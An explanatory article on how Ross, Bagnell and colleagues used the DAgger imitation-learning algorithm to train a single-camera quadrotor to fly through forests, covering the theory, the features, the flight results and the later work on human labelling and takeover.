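# How Ross, Bagnell and colleagues used DAgger to train a one-camera drone to fly through forests

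## Why copying a pilot's flights is not enough, and how DAgger corrects it

In 2012, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University taught a small four-rotor helicopter (quadrotor) to fly between the trees of a forest on its own. It weighed 420 grams and had a single forward-facing camera for detecting obstacles. Larger drones of the time used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but a lidar unit and its power supply need a bigger, more expensive aircraft. A single camera (monocular vision) doesn't measure distance directly. Software can calculate distances by comparing frames as the camera moves, but in 2012 it was too slow for fast flight through a forest. The software also works poorly when the drone flies straight ahead, because the direction from the camera to a tree barely changes between frames.

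Stéphane Ross, J. Andrew Bagnell, Martial Hebert and four co-authors did the work as part of BIRD MURI, a multi-university project funded by the US Office of Naval Research. The grant provided $7.5 million over five years for research towards a bird-sized aircraft that could cross cities and woods, according to MIT News' *flying like the birds*.

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, describe a reactive controller, which responds to the current view without building a map or planning a path. The drone flew forward at a fixed speed and height, and about ten times a second the controller set the drone's speed to the left or right. A learning algorithm derived the rule for setting that speed from a human pilot's commands, using a training method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation).

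### What a good pilot's recordings leave out

A policy is a rule that turns what a robot senses into a command. The obvious way to learn one is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy only on recordings of an expert doing the task. For the drone, each training example pairs a camera image with the command the pilot gave at that moment, and training adjusts the policy to match the pilot's commands as closely as possible. Dean Pomerleau used this method at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1980s to teach a vehicle to follow roads, with a small neural network that mapped coarse camera images to steering angles.

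Training a drone to copy a pilot is mathematically the same as training a spam filter, except that the drone's command changes the next image it receives, whereas a filter's verdict on one message doesn't affect the next message. Standard machine learning theory assumes that the examples a system encounters in use come from the same source as its training examples, but this stops being true as soon as a cloned policy starts flying the drone.

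A competent pilot flying through a forest sees a tree well ahead and turns early, so most of the recordings show straight flight with trees off to the side. The learned policy is imperfect and sooner or later points the drone at a trunk from closer than the pilot ever came. The drone then needs a hard turn, but the recordings contain none. The better the pilot, the fewer of these moments there are to learn from. A small mistake therefore leads to unfamiliar situations where further mistakes are more likely, a problem called compounding error.

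More data of the same kind does not help much. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes a driving game in which a simple linear policy learned to steer from screen images. The policy failed three or four times a lap on the track, even though its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error, which by the usual standards means learning succeeded. No amount of recorded driving fixed the problem. DAgger reduced the failures to nearly zero with the same number of examples from the teacher.

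The problem gets worse when a policy's inputs include its own recent commands. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that learns from recordings of a human driver. A driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so the car learns to brake if it has just braked. This rule predicts the recordings very well, but on the road, one mistaken touch of the brake leads to another, and the car keeps braking. The forest drone's controller also used a smoothed history of its own commands as input, so it was vulnerable to the same fault.

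### The DAgger procedure

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analysed compounding error and proposed two remedies, both of which let the learner's own behaviour shape the data. The first trains a separate policy for every time step, so a flight of 300 commands needs 300 policies. The second produces a random mixture of policies, some of them poor, and the resulting controller may be unstable. A year later, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced DAgger, which produces one ordinary policy.

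1. The expert performs the task while a computer records each situation and the command the expert gives in it.
2. A standard learning algorithm fits a policy to these recordings.
3. The learned policy takes control. For each situation it reaches, the expert supplies a corrective label, the command the expert would have given there.
4. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and the algorithm fits a fresh policy to the whole collection.
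5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for a chosen number of iterations. At the end the engineers keep whichever policy does best in validation.

The general algorithm also has a mixing weight β between 0 and 1. During data collection, the system carries out the expert's command with probability β and the learned policy's command with probability 1 − β. The expert labels every situation in both cases. Mixing helps because the earliest policies have seen few examples and make mistakes that lead to situations later policies will never meet, so labels gathered there are partly wasted. β can start at 1 and shrink by a constant factor at each iteration. The theory requires only that the average of β over all iterations tend to zero.

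In the simplest version, β is 1 in the first iteration and 0 in every later one. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell found that this often worked best, and the drone team used it. The pilot flew the aircraft only in the first iteration. After that, the drone flew under its own policy while the pilot moved a joystick that no longer controlled it, and the joystick signals were added to the training data. This was hard for the pilot.

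Keeping the old data matters as much as collecting new data, because a policy trained only on the latest corrections could forget how to fly in easy conditions. The mathematical argument for DAgger also relies on keeping the old data. Under suitable conditions, retraining on all the data so far is a "no-regret" procedure, meaning that over many rounds its average error approaches that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. In DAgger, each round's error comes from situations that the current policy reached, so if the average over rounds is low, at least one policy in the series must do well in the situations it leads to.

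### Two bounds and a worked example

Suppose a flight consists of T decisions, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and ε is the probability that the learned policy picks a different command from the expert. For behaviour cloning, ε is averaged over the situations the expert reaches, and the policy's expected total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. If ε is instead the disagreement rate in the situations the policy reaches itself, the excess is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong command can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards and flies to the end.

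A 30-second flight at 10 commands a second has T = 300 steps. If ε = 0.001, the policy makes Tε = 0.3 mistakes per flight on average. The two bounds differ only in how many steps each mistake can affect. A cloned policy may never recover from its first departure, so all 300 steps can go wrong, and the bound is 0.3 × 300 = 90 wrong steps out of 300. If u = 1, each mistake affects only one step, and the other bound is 0.3.

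To prove the uTε bound, suppose the learner flies the first part of the flight and then hands over to the expert. Moving the handover one step later adds cost only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that step, and then it adds at most u. Moving it from the start of the flight to the end takes T such shifts, which together add at most uTε.

DAgger's advantage depends on u, and u = 1 is optimistic for a drone among trees. It holds if cost only counts disagreements with the pilot. If cost instead accrues for every step remaining after a crash, one wrong command half a metre from a trunk can add close to 300, even if the expert takes over at once, and uTε rises back to 90. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell acknowledge that in the worst case u grows with T and the advantage disappears. u stays small where the expert can recover within a few steps. T may also overstate the danger, and Bagnell suggests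 reading it as the time over which one mistake can propagate. If no mistake in the forest mattered for longer than three seconds, or 30 decisions, the 0.3 expected mistakes of a cloned policy could add at most 9 to the total cost.

Both figures are worst cases. On some problems, cloning's total error does grow with the square of T, but many are less severe. The value of ε may also differ between the two methods. A learner gets into more varied and often stranger situations than a good pilot does, so the same algorithm may fit them less well, and setting both rates to 0.001 favors DAgger. As Bagnell states the guarantee, either the growing dataset becomes too hard to fit with error ε, or some policy in the series, not necessarily the last, matches the teacher with about Tε error over the whole task.

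DAgger's guarantee also requires many iterations. With unlimited data in each iteration, the number needed grows roughly in proportion to T. With a fixed number of flights per iteration, the proved figure grows with T², which for T = 300 means about 90,000 before any constants, although the three authors thought a finer analysis might reduce it to the order of T. The drone team stopped after three iterations. According to sUAS News' *Drone learns to avoid trees with a little help from a friend*, their rule was to continue until the controller avoided trees consistently. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns against treating DAgger's bounds as guarantees of performance on finite data. The bounds explain why corrections on the learner's own flights are the right data to collect, but the team could not have used them to predict that three rounds would be enough.

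### When interaction is worth the trouble

In his 2013 doctoral thesis, *Interactive Learning for Sequential Decisions and Predictions*, Ross concluded that without interaction "no learning algorithm can guarantee good performance in general". The qualifier "in general" has turned out to be important, because it leaves open the possibility of guarantees in particular cases.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that cloning can match interactive learning if the expert's policy is among those considered. The policy has to output probabilities, and training has to use the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's command. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the excess cost is then at most on the order of R log|Π| / n, where n is the number of demonstration flights,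 |Π| the number of policies considered and R the most that a whole flight can cost. T does not appear in this bound because the analysis controls the chance that the policy departs from the expert at least once during a flight. That chance, which was up to 0.3 in the worked example, falls as the number of demonstration flights grows, however long each flight is. The T²ε bound is still correct, but it assumes a given error rate, whereas Foster and colleagues asked how many flights it takes to bring the error down.

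The forest controller did not meet the condition. It was a linear formula applied to measurements of image texture and motion, and such a formula probably could not reproduce a pilot's judgement. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, note that such mismatches are common in robotics because a human demonstrator often perceives more than the robot does. Foster and colleagues also consider experts outside the class, where interaction can still help, and they count the drone flights among the practical successes of interaction.

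When the policy class cannot express the expert, cloning's performance depends on how well the demonstrations cover the situations the learner reaches. Spencer and colleagues, a group that includes Bagnell, illustrate this with a drone in a forest. Let C be the largest factor by which the learner visits any situation more often than the expert does. Cloning's excess cost is then at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. With C = 10 and the earlier numbers, this bound is 3 instead of 90. In this middle "Goldilocks" regime, a simulator can replace further questions to the expert, because it shows where the learner goes and therefore which recorded examples should get more weight. An interactive expert is indispensable only in the "hard" regime, where the learner reaches some situations that the expert never visits.

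Spencer and colleagues suspected that the middle regime is common in practice, a retreat from Bagnell's 2015 view that corrective feedback is essential. They also found that plain cloning did well on the field's standard simulated tests. With 25 demonstrations, it scored 4,605 on a running robot called HalfCheetah, compared with the expert's 4,487, though on the four-legged Ant it scored 3,353 compared with 4,186. They took this as evidence that the tests were too easy. The 2012 drone looks like a hard case under their scheme, because its pilot avoided the close approaches that the learner made by mistake.

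The drone's commands are also hard to copy exactly, because a sideways velocity is a real number and a learned policy will almost never output the pilot's precise value. If ε counts every mismatch as an error, it is close to 1 and both of the classical bounds are useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that the theory for discrete choices does not carry over. They constructed systems in which the expert is smooth and predictable and disturbances die away quickly by themselves. Any learner that sees only demonstrations and returns a similarly smooth, predictable policy can still do badly in these systems. The ratio of its error when controlling the system to its error on the demonstrations can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This happens because the learner cannot tell from its data which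 of two possible systems it faces, and imitating the expert well for one destabilises the other.

A linear controller is about as smooth and predictable as a policy can be, so the result is relevant to the drone, though a quadrotor with its own onboard stabiliser may tolerate errors far better than systems designed to make a learner fail. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that ordinary cloning limits the error if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough. A pilot who deliberately strayed towards trunks and recovered would supply some of the data that DAgger gets by letting the learner stray.

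Two papers from the summer of 2026 give other reasons for letting the learner interact with the expert. Sriraman and colleagues considered an expert who gives a random command by mistake with probability η at each step, and a learner that tries to do as well as the expert would without those mistakes. If the learner has only recordings, the number of flights it needs grows with the length H of the task like (1 − η) to the power −H. For 300 steps, that is a factor of about 20 if the expert errs 1% of the time, and nearly five million at 5%. If the learner can question the same expert along its own path, the number grows only polynomially with H. Their experiments used language models doing arithmetic. Their analysis also assumes that the expert errs equally often in both settings, whereas a pilot probably errs more when correcting a drone that is flying itself than when flying it.

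Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, argue that interaction with the expert helps by reducing what the learner must be able to represent. Suppose a pilot passes some trees on the left and others on the right for no reason that matters. Cloning and DAgger both try to reproduce those choices. An interactive learner can instead estimate how good each command would be if the expert flew on afterwards, so its model only has to be rich enough to express those values. Viano and colleagues proved that recordings alone do not allow this in general. In simulated control tasks, their algorithm, OVI, beat both cloning and DAgger, by the widest margin when the learner's neural network was much smaller than the expert's. This suggests that DAgger collects the right data but does not make full use of it. OVI's guarantee is no more practical for a human teacher,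 since the number of expert answers it requires grows with the fifth power of the task's length, though the experiments used just ten rounds of questions.

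## The forest drone and its flight tests

The aircraft was a Parrot AR.Drone, a cheap off-the-shelf quadrotor about 30 centimetres across. Its onboard electronics kept it stable and carried out velocity commands, so the learned policy did not have to control individual motors.

The policy ran on a computer on the ground, to which the drone sent 10 to 15 camera images a second over Wi-Fi. The computer turned each image into a list of numbers, multiplied each number by a learned weight and added the results to get a left-right command, which it sent back to the drone. At 1.5 metres per second, its highest speed in these tests, the drone travelled up to 15 centimetres between commands. Ross and colleagues describe the command as a sideways velocity in some places and as a turn in others.

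The Wi-Fi link also added a delay. In *Reinforcement Learning with Autonomous Small Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Cluttered Environments*, Tran, Cross and colleagues describe a later version of the system at NASA's Langley Research Center. Their newer AR.Drone 2.0 took about 0.635 seconds to get an image to the ground computer, enough time to fly 95 centimetres at 1.5 metres per second. In one of the Carnegie Mellon forest flights, the drone was still rolling hard to the left after avoiding a tree. Ross and colleagues attributed this to a small but constant delay.

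### Finding distance in a flat image

The computer divided each image into a grid of windows, 15 across and 7 down, with neighbouring windows overlapping by half. For each window it calculated 58 numbers, called features, of four types. The features all tend to change with distance, though none measures it directly. For example, bark a metre away fills a window with a few broad shapes, while woodland thirty metres away fills it with fine detail.

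Thirty of the 58 numbers come from the Radon transform, which adds up pixel values along straight lines. For each of 15 angles, the computer kept the two highest totals, which indicate strong straight edges. The totals change as a trunk gets closer and takes up more of the window. Tran and colleagues noted that branches are generally darker than the rest of the scene, so the highest totals may describe the gaps between them, and the lowest totals might be more informative.

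The structure tensor gives the direction in which brightness changes fastest at each pixel and how strong the change is. The computer sorted the directions into 15 bins and added up the strengths in each, producing 15 numbers. An upright trunk produces strong sideways changes at its edges, whereas undergrowth produces changes in many directions. Another eight numbers came from Laws' masks, small filters that respond to even brightness, edges or spots and so measure how coarse or fine the texture is.

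The last five describe optical flow, the movement of the image from one frame to the next. A near tree moves across the image faster than a distant one. As sUAS News explained, when the pilot sidesteps a close tree, the training data pair the fast image movement with a sideways command, and the controller learns to associate the two. Flow calculations can go wrong, so the computer also recorded how disordered the flow was, as a check on its quality.

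Three of the four feature types came from a Stanford University project. In *High Speed Obstacle Avoidance using Monocular Vision and Reinforcement Learning*, Michels, Saxena and Ng (2005) trained a remote-controlled car to estimate distances from single images, using laser measurements as the correct answers. They checked how often there was an obstacle within five metres in the direction the system estimated to be most open. Over 3,124 test images, this happened 23.8% of the time with no features, 6.47% with Radon features, 4.55% with a variant of the structure tensor and 2.75% with Laws' masks. Combining all three gave 2.69%. Texture in a single image therefore carries information about distance, but the three types largely duplicate one another.

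The Stanford car estimated distances first, then used a separate policy to steer. The forest drone computed its command directly from image features, so nobody had to measure the distance to a tree.

Nine further inputs did not come from the forward camera. Seven were smoothed records of past commands over different periods, which made the flight less jerky. The eighth was the drone's sideways drift, and the ninth was how far it had turned from its starting direction. Drift could change which side of a tree the drone passed. In one flight it went left, though the right looked easier, because it was already moving left. Together with the 58 features from each of 105 windows, these nine inputs brought the total to 6,099 numbers.

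### Fitting the weights

If x is the list of features and w the list of weights, the command is ŷ = wᵀx, which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up. The team found the weights by ridge regression:

w = (XᵀX + R)⁻¹Xᵀy

Each row of X holds the features of one recorded image, and y holds the pilot's commands for those images. Without R, this is ordinary least squares, which finds the weights that minimise the squared difference between the policy's commands and the pilot's. R adds a penalty for large weights.

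The penalty matters because there were 6,099 weights to set. A kilometre of flight at one metre per second, with ten commands a second, gives about 10,000 examples, many of them nearly identical. Without the penalty, least squares could easily fit chance patterns in the recordings. The team rescaled every feature to the same average and spread, and made the penalty on each one proportional to the number of features of its type. Otherwise the 3,150 Radon features could have outweighed the 525 from optical flow.

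An invented example with one feature shows how the pilot's corrections change the weights. Let x be the closeness of a tree, from 0 to 1, and y the strength of the turn away from it. The formula reduces to w = Σxy / (Σx² + r), where r is the penalty, here 0.01. The pilot turns early and never gets close, so his own flights supply only three examples, all of gentle turns: (0.1, 0.02), (0.2, 0.05) and (0.3, 0.08). The weight is 0.036 / 0.15 = 0.24. If the drone then gets as close as x = 0.9, it turns with a strength of only 0.22 and probably hits the tree.

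Now suppose the drone gets that close while flying itself, and the pilot supplies two corrective labels, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.8). Refitting on all five examples gives a weight of 1.236 / 1.60 = 0.77, and the turn at x = 0.9 rises to 0.70. But the drone now oversteers at distant trees. Its turn at x = 0.2 is 0.15, three times the pilot's, because a single weight can't produce both gentle turns far from a tree and sharp ones close up.

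The real controller was less restricted, since some of its thousands of features change mainly when a tree is near. But it was still limited to a weighted sum of those features, and better data could not change that. Tran and colleagues replaced it with kernel ridge regression, which can fit curves. After five iterations, their simulated drone crossed a forest of 1,000 trunks scattered over 200 by 100 metres without hitting any.

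### Indoor flights and the value of each feature

The Carnegie Mellon team first flew the drone indoors among artificial trees, with camouflage covering the background. A motion-capture system tracked the drone and kept it pointed at a goal while the learned policy set its left-right speed. The drone flew forward at 0.35 metres per second through 11 layouts: one empty, three with one obstacle and seven with two.

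The pilot had to intervene less after each iteration, and not at all after the third. In one two-obstacle layout, the policies from the first two iterations failed, while the third got through on a path much like the pilot's. The team collected data in the same 11 layouts in every iteration, so the results show that the policy could learn from its failures in particular places, but give little evidence of how it would fly in new ones.

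Ross and colleagues also measured how much each feature type contributed to steering. The structure tensor contributed most, followed by Laws' masks. For one image that produced a hard left turn of 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, the structure tensor contributed 0.38, Laws' masks and optical flow 0.05 each, and Radon features 0.01. The non-visual inputs contributed 0.02 in the opposite direction. Much of the structure tensor's response came from texture in the background, which indicates open space, while strong optical flow came from objects very close to the drone.

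Removing optical flow raised the imitation loss, the average squared difference from the pilot's commands, by only 6.5%. Ross and colleagues found this encouraging for aircraft that lack the computing power to calculate flow. But the average may understate the harm, because flow contributed little when the path was clear and more when an obstacle was imminent, when a poor command is most likely to cause a crash.

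### A park and a dense forest

Outdoors, the drone flew on a light tether at a fixed forward speed. Its only goals were to avoid trees and keep its original heading. The team trained one policy in a park with scattered, mostly large trees and another in a dense forest, using three iterations for each.

| | Park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Tree density | 1 per 12 × 12 m | 1 per 3 × 3 m |
| Forward speed | about 1 m/s | about 1.5 m/s |
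| Camera image | 320 × 240 pixels | 640 × 360 pixels |
| Training distance | 1 km | 1.2 km |
| Further tests of the final policy | 800 m | 400 m |
| Distance per failure, all causes | about 50 m | about 40 m |
| Distance per failure, excluding narrow-view and foliage failures | about 120 m | about 120 m |

Ross and colleagues were surprised that the drone did almost as well in the dense forest as in the park. The camera may partly explain this, because they had switched to the AR.Drone 2.0, whose sharper images probably made thin trees easier to detect. The gap was wider in time than in distance, as the drone flew for about 50 seconds between failures in the park and 27 seconds in the forest.

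The table also lacks a figure for a drone that does not steer, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose the trees stand at random, their trunks are 40 centimetres thick, and a drone 30 centimetres wide flies straight. It hits any trunk whose centre lies within 35 centimetres of its path, which happens on average every 206 metres in the park and every 13 metres in the dense forest. In the forest, the real drone flew three times as far as the unsteered one would, even with every kind of failure included, which is good evidence that it was steering usefully. The park result is much weaker evidence, unless the team aimed its flights at trees or unless low branches made the obstacles far wider than their trunks, both of which are plausible.

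The only outdoor test of the policy in a new place was in a separate, slightly denser area of the park, with one tree per 10 by 10 metres. The drone performed about as well there and once flew 100 metres without crashing, until it reached the limit of its radio link.

Some of the pilot's results are not directly comparable with the drone's. In the park, he flew more than 220 metres without hitting a tree, but that is the length of a clean run, while the drone's 50 metres is an average distance between failures. In the dense forest, he hit one thin tree in about 500 metres, counting only trunks. The drone's figure of 120 metres excludes foliage failures, but it also excludes collisions with trunks outside the camera's view. When all failures are counted for both, the pilot flew about 80 metres per failure and the drone about 40.

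Bagnell later wrote that the drone flew at "nearly the same effectiveness as a human pilot". That is a generous description of a policy that failed twice as often as the pilot. But the percentages that Ross and colleagues published for each type of failure in the forest are consistent with only about six failures by the pilot and 11 by the final policy, so chance could explain much of the difference.

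### How the drone crashed

In the park, the drone sometimes flew into large trees clearly visible in the middle of the image after the first iteration, but this rarely happened later. More training of the same kind could not easily fix the remaining failures.

Branches, leaves and other obstacles that were hard to see caused 31.7% of failures in the park. At the first camera's resolution, a branch two centimetres thick and four metres away is about one pixel wide. The pilot also had trouble distinguishing such branches from the background, so the policy could not learn from his commands how to avoid them. The training data also contained few of these branches.

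The camera's narrow field of view caused another 29.3%. Ross and colleagues call this the largest cause, although their figure for foliage and other hard-to-see obstacles is slightly higher. In the typical accident, the drone steers around one tree, then swerves away from a second that comes into view and hits the first one sideways.

The camera had a 93-degree field of view, about 46 degrees to each side, which is roughly a third as wide as a pigeon's. A tree one metre to the side of the drone's path leaves the image when the drone is still almost a metre short of it. For the next metre or so, the drone can still hit the tree, but the policy can't see it. The policy also receives a smoothed record of past commands, which indicates that the drone recently turned but not where the tree is. Tran and colleagues ran into the same problem with their drone. Ross and colleagues suggested using a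 camera with a wider view or giving the policy a small amount of memory.

A purely reactive controller has other limits that these tests did not measure. *Vision and Learning for Deliberative Monocular Cluttered Flight* (Dey, Shankar and colleagues, 2014), a paper from the same laboratory, points out that such a controller responds only to the nearest obstacles, so it can easily get stuck in a dead end, and that it is hard to direct towards a destination.

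### The 3.4-kilometre figure

The project's best-known result is that the drone avoided more than 680 trees over 3.4 kilometres. Foote (2012), on the robotics blog *Robots Using ROS*, reported this as 3.4 kilometres of autonomous flight through dense trees. The figure combines training and test flights, with 1.0 kilometres of training and 0.8 of testing in the park, and 1.2 and 0.4 in the forest, so more than half the distance was in the sparse park. It also appears to include about 720 metres of the pilot's own demonstrations, which would leave at most 2.7 kilometres of autonomous flight. The two final policies flew a total of 1.2 kilometres in the additional tests.

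The number of trees is also doubtful. Ross and colleagues report that the drone passed a tree every 7.5 metres in the park and every 5 metres in the forest, which gives about 560 trees over these distances. The larger number, 680, may have come from applying the forest's rate to all 3.4 kilometres.

A tree counted as avoided if it moved from inside the drone's camera image to the edge, but many such trees were never in the way. Ross and colleagues therefore also counted trees that the drone passed while its command exceeded a quarter of the full range. These made up 41% of the trees in the park and 62% in the forest, compared with 54% and 66% for the pilot. The drone's percentages imply that it steered firmly around roughly 300 trees.

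### More data or better data

The main evidence that DAgger helped is that the policy improved over the iterations, though not steadily. In the dense forest, the second policy did slightly worse than the first, with more failures to avoid both thin and large trees, but the third improved significantly. Ross and colleagues noted in the version of the paper they presented at a robotics conference in May 2013 that this is consistent with the theory, under which performance improves on average but can get worse in individual iterations. The drop could also be chance, since the published percentages correspond to only about 12 failures after the first iteration and 17 after the second.

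Three iterations are also far fewer than the theory requires. The first consisted of the pilot's own flights, so only two rounds of corrections went into each final policy.

A more serious difficulty is that each new policy learned from more data than the last, as well as different data. In the park, the cloned policy from the first iteration had learned from little more than 220 metres of flight, while the final policy had learned from a kilometre. Some of the improvement might have come from the extra data alone.

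Video games provide better evidence that the kind of data matters. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell compared cloning and DAgger on equal amounts of data in Super Mario Bros. as well as in the driving game. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned player never learned what to do when it was right up against one, and often got stuck. The player trained with DAgger learned to get free. The cloned drone that flew into trees in plain view seems to have had a similar problem, but the team never tested a drone trained on a full kilometre of the pilot's own flying.

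## The difficulty of labelling a flight the pilot does not control

Ross and colleagues found that labelling with a disconnected joystick caused problems that ordinary piloting does not, and they changed the procedure to deal with three of them.

### The pilot's screen

The pilot could easily choose between left and right but had trouble judging how sharply to turn. A pilot who controls the aircraft pushes the stick, sees the view swing and eases off. When the stick did not control the drone, he got no such feedback and often turned too hard. A policy that copies oversized turns can quickly get worse. The team therefore drew two vertical lines on the camera image, a white one for the policy's command and a red one for the pilot's. The red line moved left or right with the joystick and showed roughly where the drone would go if it followed his command. Ross and colleagues report that this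 improved the pilot's commands, but they do not say by how much.

The pilot also reacted late. He knows what he is about to do when he flies the drone himself, but if the policy suddenly turns towards a tree, he has to notice the turn before he can counter it. If that takes him 0.3 seconds, his correction arrives three images late at ten images a second, and the drone has flown another 45 centimetres at 1.5 metres per second. The training data then pair each image with a command meant for an earlier one. The team let him label recorded flights at a third of their real speed, which would cut the error in this example to one image and 15 centimetres, though faster flights need slower replays to keep the distance that short.

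Slow replay cannot prevent a crash, so someone still had to watch the live flight. DAgger calls for labels in every situation the policy reaches, including those just before a collision. But because the pilot could take over or force an emergency landing, the training data covered only situations inside a "safe" region. Ross and colleagues point out that DAgger's guarantee still holds if the algorithm can learn a policy that stays inside that region. The flights do not show that this condition was met, because the final policies still failed every 40 to 50 metres. These failures were often collisions with trees outside the camera's view, which better labels might not have prevented.

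The team had no similar remedy for branches that the pilot could not tell from the background, because slowing the replay did not sharpen the blurred images. He also hit thin branches when he flew the drone himself, so his demonstrations had the same flaw as his corrections. In the dense forest, the share of failures caused by branches and leaves fell slightly over the iterations, and Ross and colleagues suggested that the newer drone's camera might be the reason.

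### A test with ten students

The forest flights do not show how far a person's labels differ from what that person would do at the controls. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, measured this with ten students at the University of California, Berkeley, who taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four. The arm could rotate at its base and extend or retract, and a deep neural network controlled both movements using an overhead camera image.

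Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. The student then gave 40 more demonstrations and, separately, labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts in two rounds of 20. This allowed a comparison between behaviour cloning on 60 demonstrations and DAgger on 20 demonstrations and 40 labelled attempts. To label an attempt, students watched video at half speed and used a mouse to indicate the right movement, while an overlay showed the size of that movement. The forest pilot had much the same aids. The policies trained with retrospective labels succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for those trained only on demonstrations.

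A follow-up test with five of the students helps to explain the gap. They performed the task by remote control, then tried to reproduce their own commands in the labelling interface. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for translation, the in-and-out movement of the arm. At 0.22, one set accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The students were labelling their own runs, so strange situations created by a bad policy cannot explain the mismatch.

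The robot's own attempts took it to places where it had to back up or change direction sharply, which may still have added to the problem. On held-out examples, the policies trained with labels missed the students' commands by an average of 3.4 millimetres, compared with 2.1 for the policies trained on demonstrations. Either inconsistent labels or harder situations could have caused the difference. The forest pilot was more skilled at his task than the students were at theirs, and he had only one command to judge, so his labels may have been better.

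To remove human error, Laskey and colleagues ran a simulation in which a program that knew the best move taught a robot to cross 100 random 15-by-15 grids while avoiding penalty squares. With a linear policy, DAgger did better than cloning, but neither matched the teacher. With decision trees up to 100 levels deep, which can represent far more complicated rules, both methods matched the teacher after the same amount of data. This remained true when the teacher gave a random label 30% of the time.

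The forest controller was linear, so this result supports the drone team's choice of DAgger. But DAgger does not always help a linear policy. In another simulation, the robot had to steer to a target, and its mass quadrupled if it strayed into a distant region, where it needed different commands. The expert never entered that region, and cloning matched the expert's performance. DAgger's learner strayed into it, so a single linear rule had to fit both regions, and it never matched the expert in the region that mattered for the task. The forest controller risked a similar compromise between gentle turns far from a tree and sharp turns close to one.

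### How DAgger can settle on the worse policy

Laskey and colleagues also constructed an example in which DAgger may never find the best policy, even with unlimited data. A robot makes three choices between left and right as it descends a branching path. Its policy is so simple that it must always choose left or always choose right. The expert starts with left, but the robot sometimes slips (say, a quarter of the time) and goes right instead. The expert then chooses left twice more if the robot is on the left side of the path, or right twice if it is on the right side.

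Always going left is the better policy because it differs from the expert's choices only after a slip, an average of 0.5 times per run, while always going right differs at the first choice of every run. With enough demonstrations, cloning finds the better policy because most of the expert's choices are left.

DAgger starts from a few demonstrations, and by chance most of them may contain a slip. The first policy then always goes right. Each time it runs, it reaches the right side, where the expert labels the three choices left, right, right. Right labels outnumber left labels two to one in every new run, so retraining never changes the policy. The chance of this is one in four with a single initial demonstration and one in 64 with three.

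The example doesn't contradict DAgger's guarantee, which compares the learner with the best available policy on the situations in the collected data. Always going right is the better of the two policies on the right side of the path, but the robot should not have been there. A policy that could choose left at the start and right later would avoid this problem. For a drone, the pilot's first flights need to be good enough, and numerous enough, to keep the first policy out of places the trained policy will not need to visit.

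### Letting the person take over

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) dealt with the missing feedback by giving the person full control, a scheme known as human-gated takeover. The policy drives until the person judges the situation unsafe, takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. The training data contains only the original demonstrations and the person's commands from these recoveries.

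When the person takes over, they can feel the vehicle respond, so they don't have to guess the size of a turn. Kelly and colleagues cite aviation research in which pilots who sensed they had less control tended to overcorrect, which resembles the forest pilot's excessive turns. Taking over also prevents crashes as part of normal data collection.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger with a real car on a two-lane road, where it had to weave between simulated parked cars. A policy trained by cloning hit one of them and left the road six times. A policy trained with DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and the HG-DAgger policy had neither. The published rates imply that the first two policies each drove about a kilometre, so DAgger's one collision and one departure could easily be chance. Kelly and colleagues caution that so little data limits the statistical significance, and treat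 the result as a reason for further road tests.

The version of DAgger that Kelly and colleagues compared against also differed from the forest team's. It mixed the driver's commands with the policy's, and the driver's had an 85% chance of taking effect in the first round of corrections, falling to about 44% by the fifth. In simulation, the DAgger policies became unstable in later rounds, and Kelly and colleagues suspected that the mixed control felt to the driver like a lag in the steering and spoiled the labels. The forest pilot had no control during labelling but could slow the recording down, so the road test doesn't show whether takeover is better than the forest team's method.

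Unlike labelling a slow replay, taking over the controls requires a person to react in real time. Kelly and colleagues say that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a human cannot quickly identify and respond to danger. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, put an average user's delay at one to two seconds. At its top test speed, the forest drone would fly 1.5 to 3 metres in that time, in a forest with about one tree per 3 by 3 metres. A pilot watching closely would probably react faster, but not by enough to make the delay harmless.

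Liu and colleagues tried to recover what the person would have said during the delay. The user stopped a robot arm and typed what it should have done, and a language model chose a better movement for the moments just before the stop. These corrections raised success by an average of 17.8%. The method requires no skill with a joystick. However, the robot must be able to stop safely, and a person still has to notice the mistake before it does damage.

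### Corrections that come late

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, autumn 2026) shows that late takeovers teach the wrong lesson as well as risking a crash. Its example is a robot that drifts off its path towards a tree. If the expert steps in just before the collision, the robot learns to swerve away from trees but may not learn to stay on the path.

In tests on a simulated humanoid, the expert was a program, so its delay could be set precisely. With datasets of equal size, HG-DAgger scored 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones. When people supervised simulated cars, delays arose on their own. Some experts didn't react, some waited to see whether the car would recover, and some took over too late to prevent a crash.

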